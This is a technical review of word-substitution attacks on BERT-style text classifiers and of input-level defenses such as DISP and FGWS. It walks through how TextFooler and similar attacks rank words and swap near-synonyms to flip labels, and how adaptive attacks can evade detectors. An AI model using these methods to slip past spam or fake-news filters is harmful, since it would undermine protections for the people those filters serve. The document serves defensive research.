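# Detecting and undoing word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

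## How word-substitution attacks work and what a defense at the input can do

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sports or business for a news item. The classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on labeled examples, and many start from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from their context. For a text X, the classifier f computes a confidence f(X)_y for each possible label y and outputs the label with the highest confidence.

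A word-substitution attack is a search for a few replacement words, usually near-synonyms, that change a classifier's answer without changing how a human reader would understand the text. Spam filters and fake-news detectors are obvious targets. Some defenses retrain the classifier; others work on the text when it arrives, before or alongside classification. Following one attack from start to finish is the easiest way to see what the second kind of defense has to deal with.

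### The attack on one short review

In an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an attack program called TextFooler changed the restaurant review "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". A BERT classifier labeled the new version negative.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who cannot look inside the victim classifier, and can only send it texts and read off labels and confidences. Each run of the classifier on one text is a query. The attacker begins by finding out which words matter, deleting each in turn and noting how far the confidence in the true label y falls:

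I(w) = f(X)_y − f(X without w)_y

If the deletion alone changes the label, the rise in confidence for the new label also counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier is 98% sure the review is positive, and that this falls to 70% without "great", 74% without "perfect" and 97% without "server". The attacker then starts with "great" because deleting it lowers the confidence most.

To find candidate replacements for "great", TextFooler looks up its 50 nearest neighbors among word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways are close together. It drops candidates that fall below a similarity threshold, are a different part of speech, or change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. The attacker then tries each remaining candidate in the sentence, using one query for each. If any candidates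 change the label, the attacker chooses the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most (say "tremendous", down to 81%) and moves on to "perfect". This continues until the label changes or there are no more words to replace.

The attack cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and making 1,134 queries per review on average. On short news items accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack had to change 22% of the words. The attack relies on the confidence scores the classifier returns, and much of its effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random and left everything else the same, accuracy on the news items stayed at 80.8%.

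It is less clear that readers notice no difference. Jin and colleagues asked people to label short film reviews before and after the attack, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. On three datasets, Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators recognized the intended sentiment in 90 to 96% of the original texts but in only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions. Perhaps one "successful" attack in ten has damaged the meaning, and it is hard to fault a defense for failing to recover the original label from such a text.

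### Five attacks and where their synonyms come from

TextFooler is one of five attacks often used as tests. The five differ mainly in their synonym sets, the lists of replacements they allow for each word.

The oldest of these attacks is the genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It takes a word's synonyms from its neighbors among GloVe word vectors after "counter-fitting", which moves synonyms together and antonyms apart. Without this correction, "good" and "bad" sit close together because they appear in the same contexts. A language model then removes neighbors that do not fit the surrounding words. The search keeps 60 altered copies of the text and makes new ones by combining words from two copies, favoring copies that are already close to fooling the classifier. In one review, changing "terrible" to "horrific" or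 "horrifying", along with two milder swaps, changed the classifier's prediction from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. For each word, it finds the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most, then orders the words by that drop multiplied by a weight for how much the original word mattered. Sometimes one swap is enough to change the classification, as when replacing "funny" with "laughable" took a film review from 96.7% positive to 74.8% negative.

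Like the genetic attack, TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors. BAE, introduced by Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The result is usually grammatical, but BERT may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", so BAE discards proposals that change the sentence's meaning too much. Some versions also insert words. BERT-Attack also gets its candidates from BERT but leaves the original word visible, which produces candidates closer in meaning and requires only one run of BERT for all positions. For sentiment tasks, it filters out antonyms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *BERT-ATTACK* that the attack needed 454 queries per film review, against 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack, and reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, the lowest of the three.

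All five attacks use the classifier's confidence scores, but hiding these scores does not prevent every attack. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes one that uses only the predicted label. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label, and then improves the result with a genetic search.

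The datasets recur as well. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, known as IMDb, contains strongly positive or strongly negative film reviews. SST-2 is the two-label version of the treebank that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). The treebank has sentiment labels on 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. The usual versions of the other three datasets come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015).

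| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training / test texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews | positive, negative | 25,000 / 25,000 | about 215 words |
| SST-2 | single sentences with a sentiment | positive, negative | drawn from 11,855 sentences | one sentence |
| AG's News | title and description of news items | world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 / 7,600 | about 40 words |
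| Yahoo! Answers | questions with their best answer | ten topics | 1,400,000 / 60,000 | about 30 words |
| Yelp | reviews of businesses | positive, negative | 560,000 / 38,000 | about 150 words |

Length matters when comparing results across these sets. An attacker has many words to try in a long review, and a few changes are harder to spot among 200 words than among 40.

### Four ways to treat an incoming text

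Suppose the "tremendous" and "faultless" review arrives at a classifier, and the operator wants to keep the way the classifier reaches its decisions.

The operator can use a detector to flag text that appears to have been tampered with, then send it to a person or discard it. Detection alone does not provide the correct label.

A defense can also restore the text by guessing which words are substitutes and replacing them with more likely ones. For example, it might replace "tremendous" with "great". It doesn't need to find the original word, since any word that brings back the correct label will do. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, combine flagging and restoring in a rule with a detector D and a corrector E, where the output is f(X) if D(X) is false and E(X) if D(X) is true. Other systems use purification, which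 skips the detector and alters every input, attacked or not, so that any attack loses its effect.

Encoding replaces every word in a synonym group with the same token before the text reaches the classifier. If "great" and "tremendous" share a token, swapping one for the other doesn't change the classifier's input. The drawbacks are that encoding also removes real differences between the words, and that the classifier must be trained on encoded text.

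A voting defense makes many copies of the text, alters each at random, and adds up the classifier's predictions. An attack depends on a particular combination of words, so random changes are likely to break it in most copies, while an ordinary review should keep its label. Some voting schemes also provide a certificate, a proof that no substitution within stated limits can change the label of a given input. The system can also use voting to detect attacks, by flagging any text where the vote differs from the classifier's prediction on the text as received.

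Published classifications group these defenses differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classifies synonym encoding as "perturbation identification". That label fits badly because an encoder doesn't detect whether anyone has changed a word.

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by adding attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues saw no gain from it, but in the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Searching for an Effective Defender*, it raised BERT's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%. A defense at the input instead processes each text before it reaches the classifier. In principle, it needs no attacked training examples, and it can be used with an adversarially trained classifier as well as an ordinary one.

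Defenses based on restoring, encoding or voting often need their own synonym list, which may differ from the attacker's. For example, a defense built around WordNet may not cover the substitutes that BERT proposes in context. The benchmark forbids defenses from using the attacker's list because defenders cannot control which synonyms attackers use.

### How to score a defense

In an invented example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. An attacker works on those 90 and succeeds with 50, so 40 of the 100 texts still get the right label and the after-attack accuracy is 40%. The attack's success rate is 50 out of 90, or 56%. A tester then gives a detector the 50 successful attacks, mixed with their 50 original texts.

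| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked texts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary texts | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If a detector flags 40 of 50 attacked texts and 5 of 50 ordinary ones, its true positive rate, or recall, is 80%, the share of attacked texts it flags. Its false positive rate is 10%, the share of ordinary texts it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that were attacked, 40 of 45, or 89%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 84%.

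F1 depends heavily on the share of texts that are attacks. Half the texts in this test are attacks, as is common in published tests, but a real service may see far fewer. If only 10 of 1,000 texts were attacks, the same detector would catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms. Precision would drop to about 7% and F1 to about 14%, even though the detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random attacked text scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three attacked texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score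 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacked text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an area of 0.89.

Restored accuracy is the share of attacked texts that the classifier labels correctly after the defense has altered them. If the defense recovers 30 of the 50 texts on which the attack succeeded, restored accuracy is 60%. Some papers also count the texts on which the attack failed. If the defense doesn't harm those 40 texts, the same system scores 70 out of 100. A reader also needs the accuracy on ordinary texts with the defense on, because a defense can score well on attacked texts and still cause errors on ordinary ones.

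Accuracy figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 12.5% accuracy on AG's News. The benchmark, which capped the number of queries and the share of words an attacker may change, reported 19.1%, and Wang and colleagues list 61.3% for nominally the same attack on the same kind of classifier and dataset. Such differences in setup can affect accuracy more than the choice between two defenses does, so it is safer to compare systems tested side by side.

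### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the attacker runs the loop against the undefended classifier, and the tester gives the finished texts to the defense afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the classifier and its defense together. The simplest adaptive attack keeps the same loop but sends every query to the whole defended system. If that system includes a detector, a candidate succeeds only when it changes the label and the detector does not flag it. Wang and colleagues call the two tests static and targeted attack evaluation.

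A good score against static attacks is weak evidence that a defense will withstand adaptive ones. A static attack's loop stops at the first wrong label, so the finished text often sits barely past the classifier's decision boundary. The "horrific" review ended at 59.8% positive, and one of Ren and colleagues' news items changed topic with a confidence of 33.8% in the new label, though replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" moved another item to the wrong topic at 86.7%. A slight disturbance can push a borderline text back to the right label, so a defense that does little more than disturb its input will appear strong. An attacker who sees the defended system's answers can keep substituting words until the disturbed text gets the wrong label too. Such an attacker can also avoid traces that a detector relies on, such as unusually rare words, which a static attacker ignores because its loop doesn't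 penalize them. Since an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static text, the static score may overstate the strength of the defense but can't understate it.

The static attacker's access is also odd, because it allows hundreds of queries to the bare classifier but none to the service that people actually use. If the defense sits in front of the classifier, every query to the service goes through both. An attacker without access to the bare classifier could prepare the texts on another model, but such texts transfer poorly. On IMDb, Jin and colleagues found that classifiers were still 75 to 90% accurate on texts built to fool a different classifier.

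Running the existing attack with queries to the defended system is the mildest adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that an attacker has to tailor the attack to each defense. A defense that withstands an off-the-shelf attack with query access may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied how it works.

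## DISP: a trained model that finds changed words and replaces them

DISP undoes word substitutions with two models built on BERT, one that finds the changed words and one that chooses better words to replace them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* as, to their knowledge, the first defense for text that required no retraining of the classifier. It covers misspellings as well as substituted words.

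### Finding the changed words

The first model, the discriminator, labels every token (a word or piece of a word) as perturbed or not. BERT turns each token t_i into a vector T_i of 768 numbers, which depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token. A logistic regression then computes a score for each label c, with 0 for untouched and 1 for perturbed, and DISP takes the label with the higher score:

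r_i = argmax_c (w_c · T_i + b_c)

The flagged tokens form the set R = {t_i : r_i = 1}. In TextFooler's version of the restaurant review, a perfect discriminator would flag "tremendous", "assumed", "faultless" and "services".

Training requires texts in which the changed tokens are known. Zhou and colleagues produce them by running simulated attacks on ordinary training texts, drawing new examples in every pass over the data. Their simulated attacks come in five kinds. Three work on characters: they insert a letter, delete one, or swap two adjacent ones. The other two replace a whole word, either with a random word or with one of its ten nearest neighbors among word vectors. The loss is the cross-entropy between the true labels c_i and the probabilities p_i that the softmax function computes from the two scores:

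L_find = − Σ_i log p_i(c_i)

This is large wherever the discriminator gave the true label a low probability.

### Choosing a replacement

For each flagged token, the second model, the embedding estimator, receives a window of five tokens: two on each side, and a mask in place of the suspect. BERT computes a vector G_i for the masked position, and a matrix W with 768 rows and 300 columns converts it into an estimated word vector:

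e_i = G_i W

The estimator needs no attacked texts for training. Any word in an ordinary corpus will do as an example, since its true vector v(t_i) is known. The loss is the mean squared error, averaged over all positions:

L_restore = (1/300) ‖e_i − v(t_i)‖²

With a masked language model, the replacement could instead be any word in the model's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues decided against using one because a good language model needs a lot of training text, and because they assumed that any word close in meaning to the original would restore the correct label.

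DISP turns e_i into a word by choosing the word with the nearest vector in fastText, a published collection of word vectors. Comparing e_i with all n vectors of k numbers each would take time proportional to kn, so DISP links the vectors in advance into a layered graph (a "hierarchical navigable small world graph"). A search starts in the sparse top layer, moves from neighbor to neighbor toward e_i, and continues in the denser layers below. This takes time proportional to k log n, although the search may occasionally miss the nearest vector. DISP then replaces the flagged word with the word it found, and the classifier labels the repaired text.

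The estimator has very little context. For "tremendous" it would receive "server was" and "and we", which don't indicate whether the server was good or bad. The squared error makes this worse, because the estimate that minimizes it is the average of the vectors of all the words that could fill the gap, weighted by their probability. If "great" and "terrible" fit equally well, the ideal estimate lies halfway between their vectors, and the nearest word to that point may express no opinion.

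### Results on the simulated attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP with a BERT classifier on SST-2 and IMDb. For each test text, they made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the classifier's prediction. If none did, they kept the version that left the classifier least confident. The table gives the discriminator's token-level F1 and the classifier's accuracy without and with DISP. The second column shows what each attack did to the last word of "Old-form moviemaking at its best".

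| Simulated attack | "best" becomes | SST-2: token F1 | SST-2: accuracy without → with DISP | IMDb: token F1 | IMDb: accuracy without → with DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | beast | 0.93 | 65.0% → 82.8% | 0.65 | 85.9% → 93.1% |
| Delete a letter | bet | 0.89 | 65.4% → 82.8% | 0.61 | 86.0% → 93.0% |
| Swap two letters | bets | 0.91 | 67.7% → 83.0% | 0.64 | 85.7% → 93.0% |
| Random word | aggrandize | 0.73 | 53.9% → 77.7% | 0.45 | 84.7% → 92.8% |
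| Embedding neighbor | way | 0.51 | 65.6% → 77.8% | 0.20 | 86.2% → 93.5% |

On unattacked texts, the classifier scored 92.3% on SST-2 with or without DISP, but DISP lowered its IMDb score from 94.3% to 93.8%.

Of the five attacks, swapping words for their embedding neighbors is the closest to TextFooler's substitutions and the hardest for the discriminator to detect, but accuracy still recovers well. Against these swaps, the main alternative, retraining the classifier on attacked texts, reached at best 76.8% on SST-2 and 88.2% on IMDb. DISP did one point better on SST-2's short texts and about five points better on IMDb's long ones.

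The attack was mild, however. Its 50 versions are independent random tries, whereas TextFooler builds each replacement on the ones before it. The example test set described in joey1993's *BERT Defender*, the code repository for DISP, has only one altered word per text. On IMDb, BERT's accuracy was 86% under the embedding-neighbor attack, compared with 13.6% under TextFooler. The substitutions also didn't reliably preserve meaning. "Way" is not a synonym of "best", for example, and a word that fits its sentence so badly should be easier to spot than a near-synonym.

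### Why accuracy recovers when most changed words go unfound

On SST-2, replacing words with their embedding neighbors lowered the classifier's accuracy by 26.8 points, and DISP recovered 12.3 of those points, or 46%. This is roughly what one would expect, because the discriminator's recall was 55%, meaning it found about half of the changed words.

The IMDb results are harder to explain, because the accuracy DISP recovered seems to have had little to do with how many changed words it found. The discriminator found only 21% of the words replaced with embedding neighbors, but DISP recovered 7.3 of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, or 90%. For words with inserted letters, the discriminator found 51% and DISP recovered 86% of the lost accuracy.

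The estimator receives five tokens however long the review is, so Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that long reviews provide richer context for restoring words can't apply to it. Its error was larger on IMDb (a root-mean-square error of 0.103, against 0.044 on SST-2), and the discriminator did worse there too.

Length probably matters in another way. Most of the attacked IMDb reviews never changed label, so missing an altered word in them does no harm. The others changed label after a small alteration among some 260 words, so many of them were probably borderline, and almost any further change could restore the original label. DISP does make further changes. With precision and recall both near 20%, it flags about as many tokens as the attack altered, and about four in five of the flagged tokens were unaltered.

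*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) provides some independent support for this. Replacing a random quarter of the words in finished TextFooler attacks on SST-2 with WordNet synonyms, without trying to find the changed words, raised accuracy from 36.2% to 59.6%. Inserting random neutral adverbs instead raised it to 54.9%. Both methods disturb the text more than DISP does, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is also possible that the substitutions that changed a label were the most jarring ones, and that DISP found those more often than its average recall implies. Recall on the reviews whose label changed would settle this, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it separately.

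DISP can restore a classifier's original prediction without restoring the original words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labeled negative. DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little", missed "odoriferous", and changed "a", which the attack had left alone, to "the". The classifier then labeled the text positive again, with 79.3% confidence.

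### Errors of finding and errors of restoring

To separate the two kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues kept the discriminator's flags on SST-2 but put the original word back at every flagged position. Over all five attacks, accuracy was 84.3% with the original words and 80.8% with the estimator's. A perfect estimator would therefore have added 3.5 points. Another 8.0 points separate 84.3% from the 92.3% that the classifier reaches on unattacked texts, and these are due to changed words that the discriminator missed. (False alarms play no part in them, since putting the original word back at an innocent position changes nothing.)

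The imbalance is even greater for embedding neighbors. Restoring the original words wherever DISP detected a change would have added only 1.4 points, while the changed words it missed account for 13.1. The discriminator is therefore the first part of DISP to improve against near-synonyms.

The estimator's mistakes are easier to see, though, and Zhou and colleagues print several cases:

- In "Mr. Tsai is a very orignal artist in his medium", DISP replaced the misspelled word with "imaginative". This is not the original word, but the label came out right.
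- In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the last word with "that", and the classifier labeled the sentence positive. The flagged word carried all of the sentiment, and the words before it could introduce any reaction whatever.
- In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", a positive sentence with three misspellings, it restored "painfully" correctly but turned "funny" into "silly" and "bad" into "one". The classifier labeled the result negative.

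In the last case, the attacker changed several words close together. DISP computes the estimated vectors from the uncorrected text, so the window for "funny" still contained the damaged "painfulily". Word-substitution attacks often change neighboring words, as in "assumed faultless services" in TextFooler's version of the restaurant review.

A spelling checker would have easily repaired the second and third sentences. Running one before DISP raised overall accuracy on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the character attacks. On IMDb, the same combination lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 90.9% because the checker changed too many words that no attack had altered.

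### Other data and stronger attacks

An operator using someone else's classifier may not have its training texts. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained both parts of DISP on IMDb and used them to defend a classifier for SST-2. Overall accuracy under attack was 80.1%, compared with 80.8% when DISP was trained on SST-2 itself. For embedding-neighbor substitutions, it was 76.8% compared with 77.8%. The loss is small, but both datasets consist of film reviews, so the result gives little evidence of how well DISP would transfer to other kinds of text, such as medical text. The simulated attacks also stayed the same, so the experiment did not test DISP against new ones.

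DISP was also tested on a different task, judging whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. Attacks reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP brought it back to 55.0%. The first drop may overstate the classifier's errors, because a random word or a misspelling can easily make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. In that case, the classifier's new answer is correct and the test's label no longer fits the sentence.

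TextFooler is a more serious test. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) ran it against BERT with and without DISP. Besides SST-2 and IMDb, they used MR, a set of roughly 20-word sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.

| Dataset | Ordinary texts: without → with DISP | After TextFooler: without → with DISP |
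|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.4% → 91.7% | 12.4% → 82.0% |
| SST-2 | 93.1% → 91.6% | 39.8% → 70.4% |
| MR | 86.2% → 82.0% | 16.9% → 42.2% |
| MNLI | 84.0% → 76.3% | 11.3% → 35.1% |

Wang, Bao and colleagues, who report nearly the same figures for DISP, assume an attacker who can query the defended model, so their test is probably the mildest kind of adaptive test. DISP again does best on long reviews. On MR and MNLI it leaves most texts open to attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by 4 and 8 points respectively, a large loss if attacks are rare. MR and SST-2 contain similar sentences, and the gap between their results may partly reflect the amount of training data, since MR has 9,000 training texts and SST-2 has 67,000. DISP also needs more computing because it adds two BERT-sized models to the classifier. Bao and colleagues' own defense, which adds none, ran twice as fast.

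DISP is middling at detecting attacked texts. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) measured its F1 scores at 65% to 71% on SST-2 and IMDb, against PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 67% on a test set that is half attacks. DISP's detection accuracy of 67 to 74% was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Its F1 was higher on AG's News, at 83 to 87%. Mozes and colleagues found that DISP caught 57 to 70% of genetic and PWWS attacks on the two film-review sets, with false positive rates of 9 to 12%, and that a simple rule based on word frequency usually did better.

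### What training on known attacks is worth against unknown ones

The discriminator learns from examples of altered text, so how well it detects a new attack depends on how closely that attack's changes resemble the ones in its training data. Two later experiments with other trained detectors give some idea of how well such training transfers to new attacks.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on others. Trained on DeepWordBug, which makes character edits, it reached an F1 of 0.943 on new DeepWordBug texts, 0.875 on TextFooler's and only 0.649 on BERT-Attack's. Trained on BERT-Attack, the same detector scored 0.844 on that attack and 0.862 on DeepWordBug. Learning to spot subtle substitutions seems to prepare a detector for crude ones better than the reverse.

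Wang, Bao and colleagues report more encouraging results on attacks absent from training. They trained a BERT model to separate attacked texts from ordinary ones, using examples from four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and tested it on three others. On one of these, the genetic attack, its F1 was 85.0% on SST-2 and 81.3% on IMDb, compared with 90.3% and 89.4% on TextFooler. The drop on IMDb came mostly from missed attacks, as recall was 70.9% on the genetic attack and 83.2% on TextFooler. The detector in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) also remained effective on attacks it was not trained on.

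These results are compatible. The genetic attack and TextFooler share their source of synonyms, so training a detector on one in effect also trains it for the other. Wang, Bao and colleagues similarly note that attacks at the same level, on characters or on words, produce similar texts, but that differences between attacks still limit a detector trained on particular ones. They also found that a detector needs far fewer examples to learn misspellings. With 100 attacked examples, accuracy reached 95.0% on DeepWordBug but only 74.6% on TextFooler, where it kept rising until about 4,000 examples.

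Three of the five attacks that DISP simulates for training are misspellings, a fourth inserts random words, and the fifth replaces words with their neighbors in embedding space without checking that they fit the sentence. A discriminator trained on these should do well against typos and clumsy substitutions, but its training includes few grammatical, context-aware replacements like those of BERT-Attack. More varied training attacks would probably help. Some later detectors avoid the problem by using a model pretrained to recognize replaced words, with no attacks in its training.

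Even with better training data, an attacker could still search for texts that the detector doesn't flag. When Wang, Bao and colleagues made TextFooler discard every text that their detector flagged, the attack still succeeded on 41.9% of IMDb reviews, down from 86.6%, even though the detector's training data had included TextFooler's output.

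## FGWS: using the rarity of substituted words to detect attacks

DISP has to learn from examples what an altered word looks like. Mozes and colleagues detect tampering without such training, using their finding that the words an attack inserts are usually much rarer than the words it replaces. Their detector, FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), swaps the rare words in a text for common words of similar meaning and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in its original answer.

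### How large the frequency gap is

Mozes and colleagues measure a word's frequency as the natural logarithm of its count in the classifier's training texts. The classifier under attack was RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.9, and their substitutes 4.4. These correspond to about 990 and 80 occurrences, so a typical substitute was about twelve times rarer than the word it replaced.

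The table gives the same measurement for four attacks. The random attack replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms. The prioritized attack also chooses words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Cohen's d is the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.5 is a moderate difference and 0.8 a large one.

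| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | d | Substitutes found in training texts | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
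| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The gap might come only from words that are absent from the classifier's training texts, such as "undecomposed", which PWWS once used in place of "good". The last two columns exclude these words. On IMDb this makes little difference, but on SST-2 the effect for PWWS drops from large to less than moderate. SST-2's training texts are short and contain fewer different words, so more synonyms are missing from them. If missing words count as zero, the means imply that about 12% of PWWS's substitutes on IMDb and 27% on SST-2 never occur in the training texts.

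In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found the same gap on other data, AG's News and Yelp. With PWWS on AG's News, the median number of occurrences fell from 889 for the original words to 24 for the substitutes. With TextFooler on Yelp, it fell from 4,240 to 19. BERT-Attack was the exception, with a median that fell only from 4,521 to 3,398 on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack relies less on words the classifier doesn't know because its loose limits on meaning let it choose words that are effective in themselves.

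### Why synonym search leads to rare words

Much of the gap seems to come from the synonym lists. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so a few common words make up much of any text while most of the vocabulary is rare. A word picked from a text is therefore likely to be common. A thesaurus lists its synonyms regardless of how often people use them, so most will be rarer than the word itself. The results for the random attack are consistent with this explanation, since it has the largest gap in the table even though it doesn't use the classifier.

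Choosing synonyms for their effect on the classifier does not always make the substitutes rarer. The prioritized attack differs from the random one only in this choice. Against RoBERTa on IMDb, its substitutes were slightly more common (3.6 versus 3.4), but against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, they were rarer (2.8 versus 3.5). RoBERTa has seen far more text than the training reviews and can break an unfamiliar word into pieces, which may explain why rare words affect it less.

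Rare words do cause errors, though. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used random substitution to make two versions of each IMDb test review, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher. The classifiers were less accurate on the lower-frequency versions. Across six attacks, three classifiers and two datasets, average word frequency also fell in 91% of the attacked texts and rose in 8%.

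A substitute may also be evidence for the wrong label. Hauser and colleagues checked which class each word was relatively most common in. This was the true class for 75% of the words that PWWS removed from Yelp reviews, but for only 34% of the substitutes. Such a swap would also mislead a classifier that only counted words.

Some rare substitutes are bad synonyms. Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers short fragments with one changed word and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for only 24% of TextFooler's changes and 13% of PWWS's. Jin and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 92% agreement, but they had asked people to label whole texts, and a review can stay positive even when one of its phrases no longer makes sense. A frequency check may therefore work partly by catching bad synonyms, which a more careful attacker would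 avoid.

### The algorithm

FGWS needs a table φ of log word frequencies in the classifier's training texts, a source of synonyms, and two thresholds, δ for word rarity and γ for the drop in the classifier's confidence. Given a text X, it works as follows.

1. It collects the rare words: X_E = {x in X : φ(x) < δ}.
2. For each rare word x, it builds a candidate set S(x) from the word's WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbors among GloVe vectors.
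3. It finds the most frequent candidate, x' = argmax φ(w) over all w in S(x), and replaces x with x' if φ(x') > φ(x). The result is a new text X'.
4. It runs the classifier on both texts. With y as the label for X, it flags X as attacked if f(X)_y − f(X')_y > γ.

FGWS needs two classifier queries per text, plus some table lookups. It replaces all rare words, whereas DISP tries to identify the ones an attacker inserted. FGWS then uses the change in the classifier's output to decide whether the text was attacked.

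Mozes and colleagues set K to the average number of WordNet synonyms per word, which was 6 on IMDb and 8 on SST-2. To tune δ, they ran the prioritized attack on a validation set of about a thousand texts and tried eleven values. These were every tenth percentile of the log frequencies of replaceable words in the training texts. They set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the unattacked validation texts.

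FGWS therefore relies on a simulated attack, but only to set a threshold. The overlap in synonyms is more serious, because FGWS and three of the four test attacks all draw them from WordNet. When PWWS replaces a word with a WordNet synonym, the original word is often among FGWS's candidate replacements. It may well also be the most frequent candidate, since the attack probably started from a common word.

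### The algorithm on individual texts

The PWWS attack on the "smart sweet" romantic comedy, whose label DISP recovered without restoring its words, shows FGWS at its best. RoBERTa labeled the attacked text negative with a confidence of 56.3%. The substitutes "impertinent" and "odoriferous" both fall below δ, and their most frequent candidates are "smart" and "sweet", so FGWS recovers the original sentence exactly. RoBERTa is 99.9% sure that this is positive, which leaves 0.1% for negative:

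f(X)_negative − f(X')_negative = 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562

FGWS can detect an attack without recovering the original words. The genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which RoBERTa labeled positive with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and RoBERTa then labeled the text negative with 91.3% confidence. The score is the drop in the probability of the positive label, 0.887 − 0.087 = 0.800.

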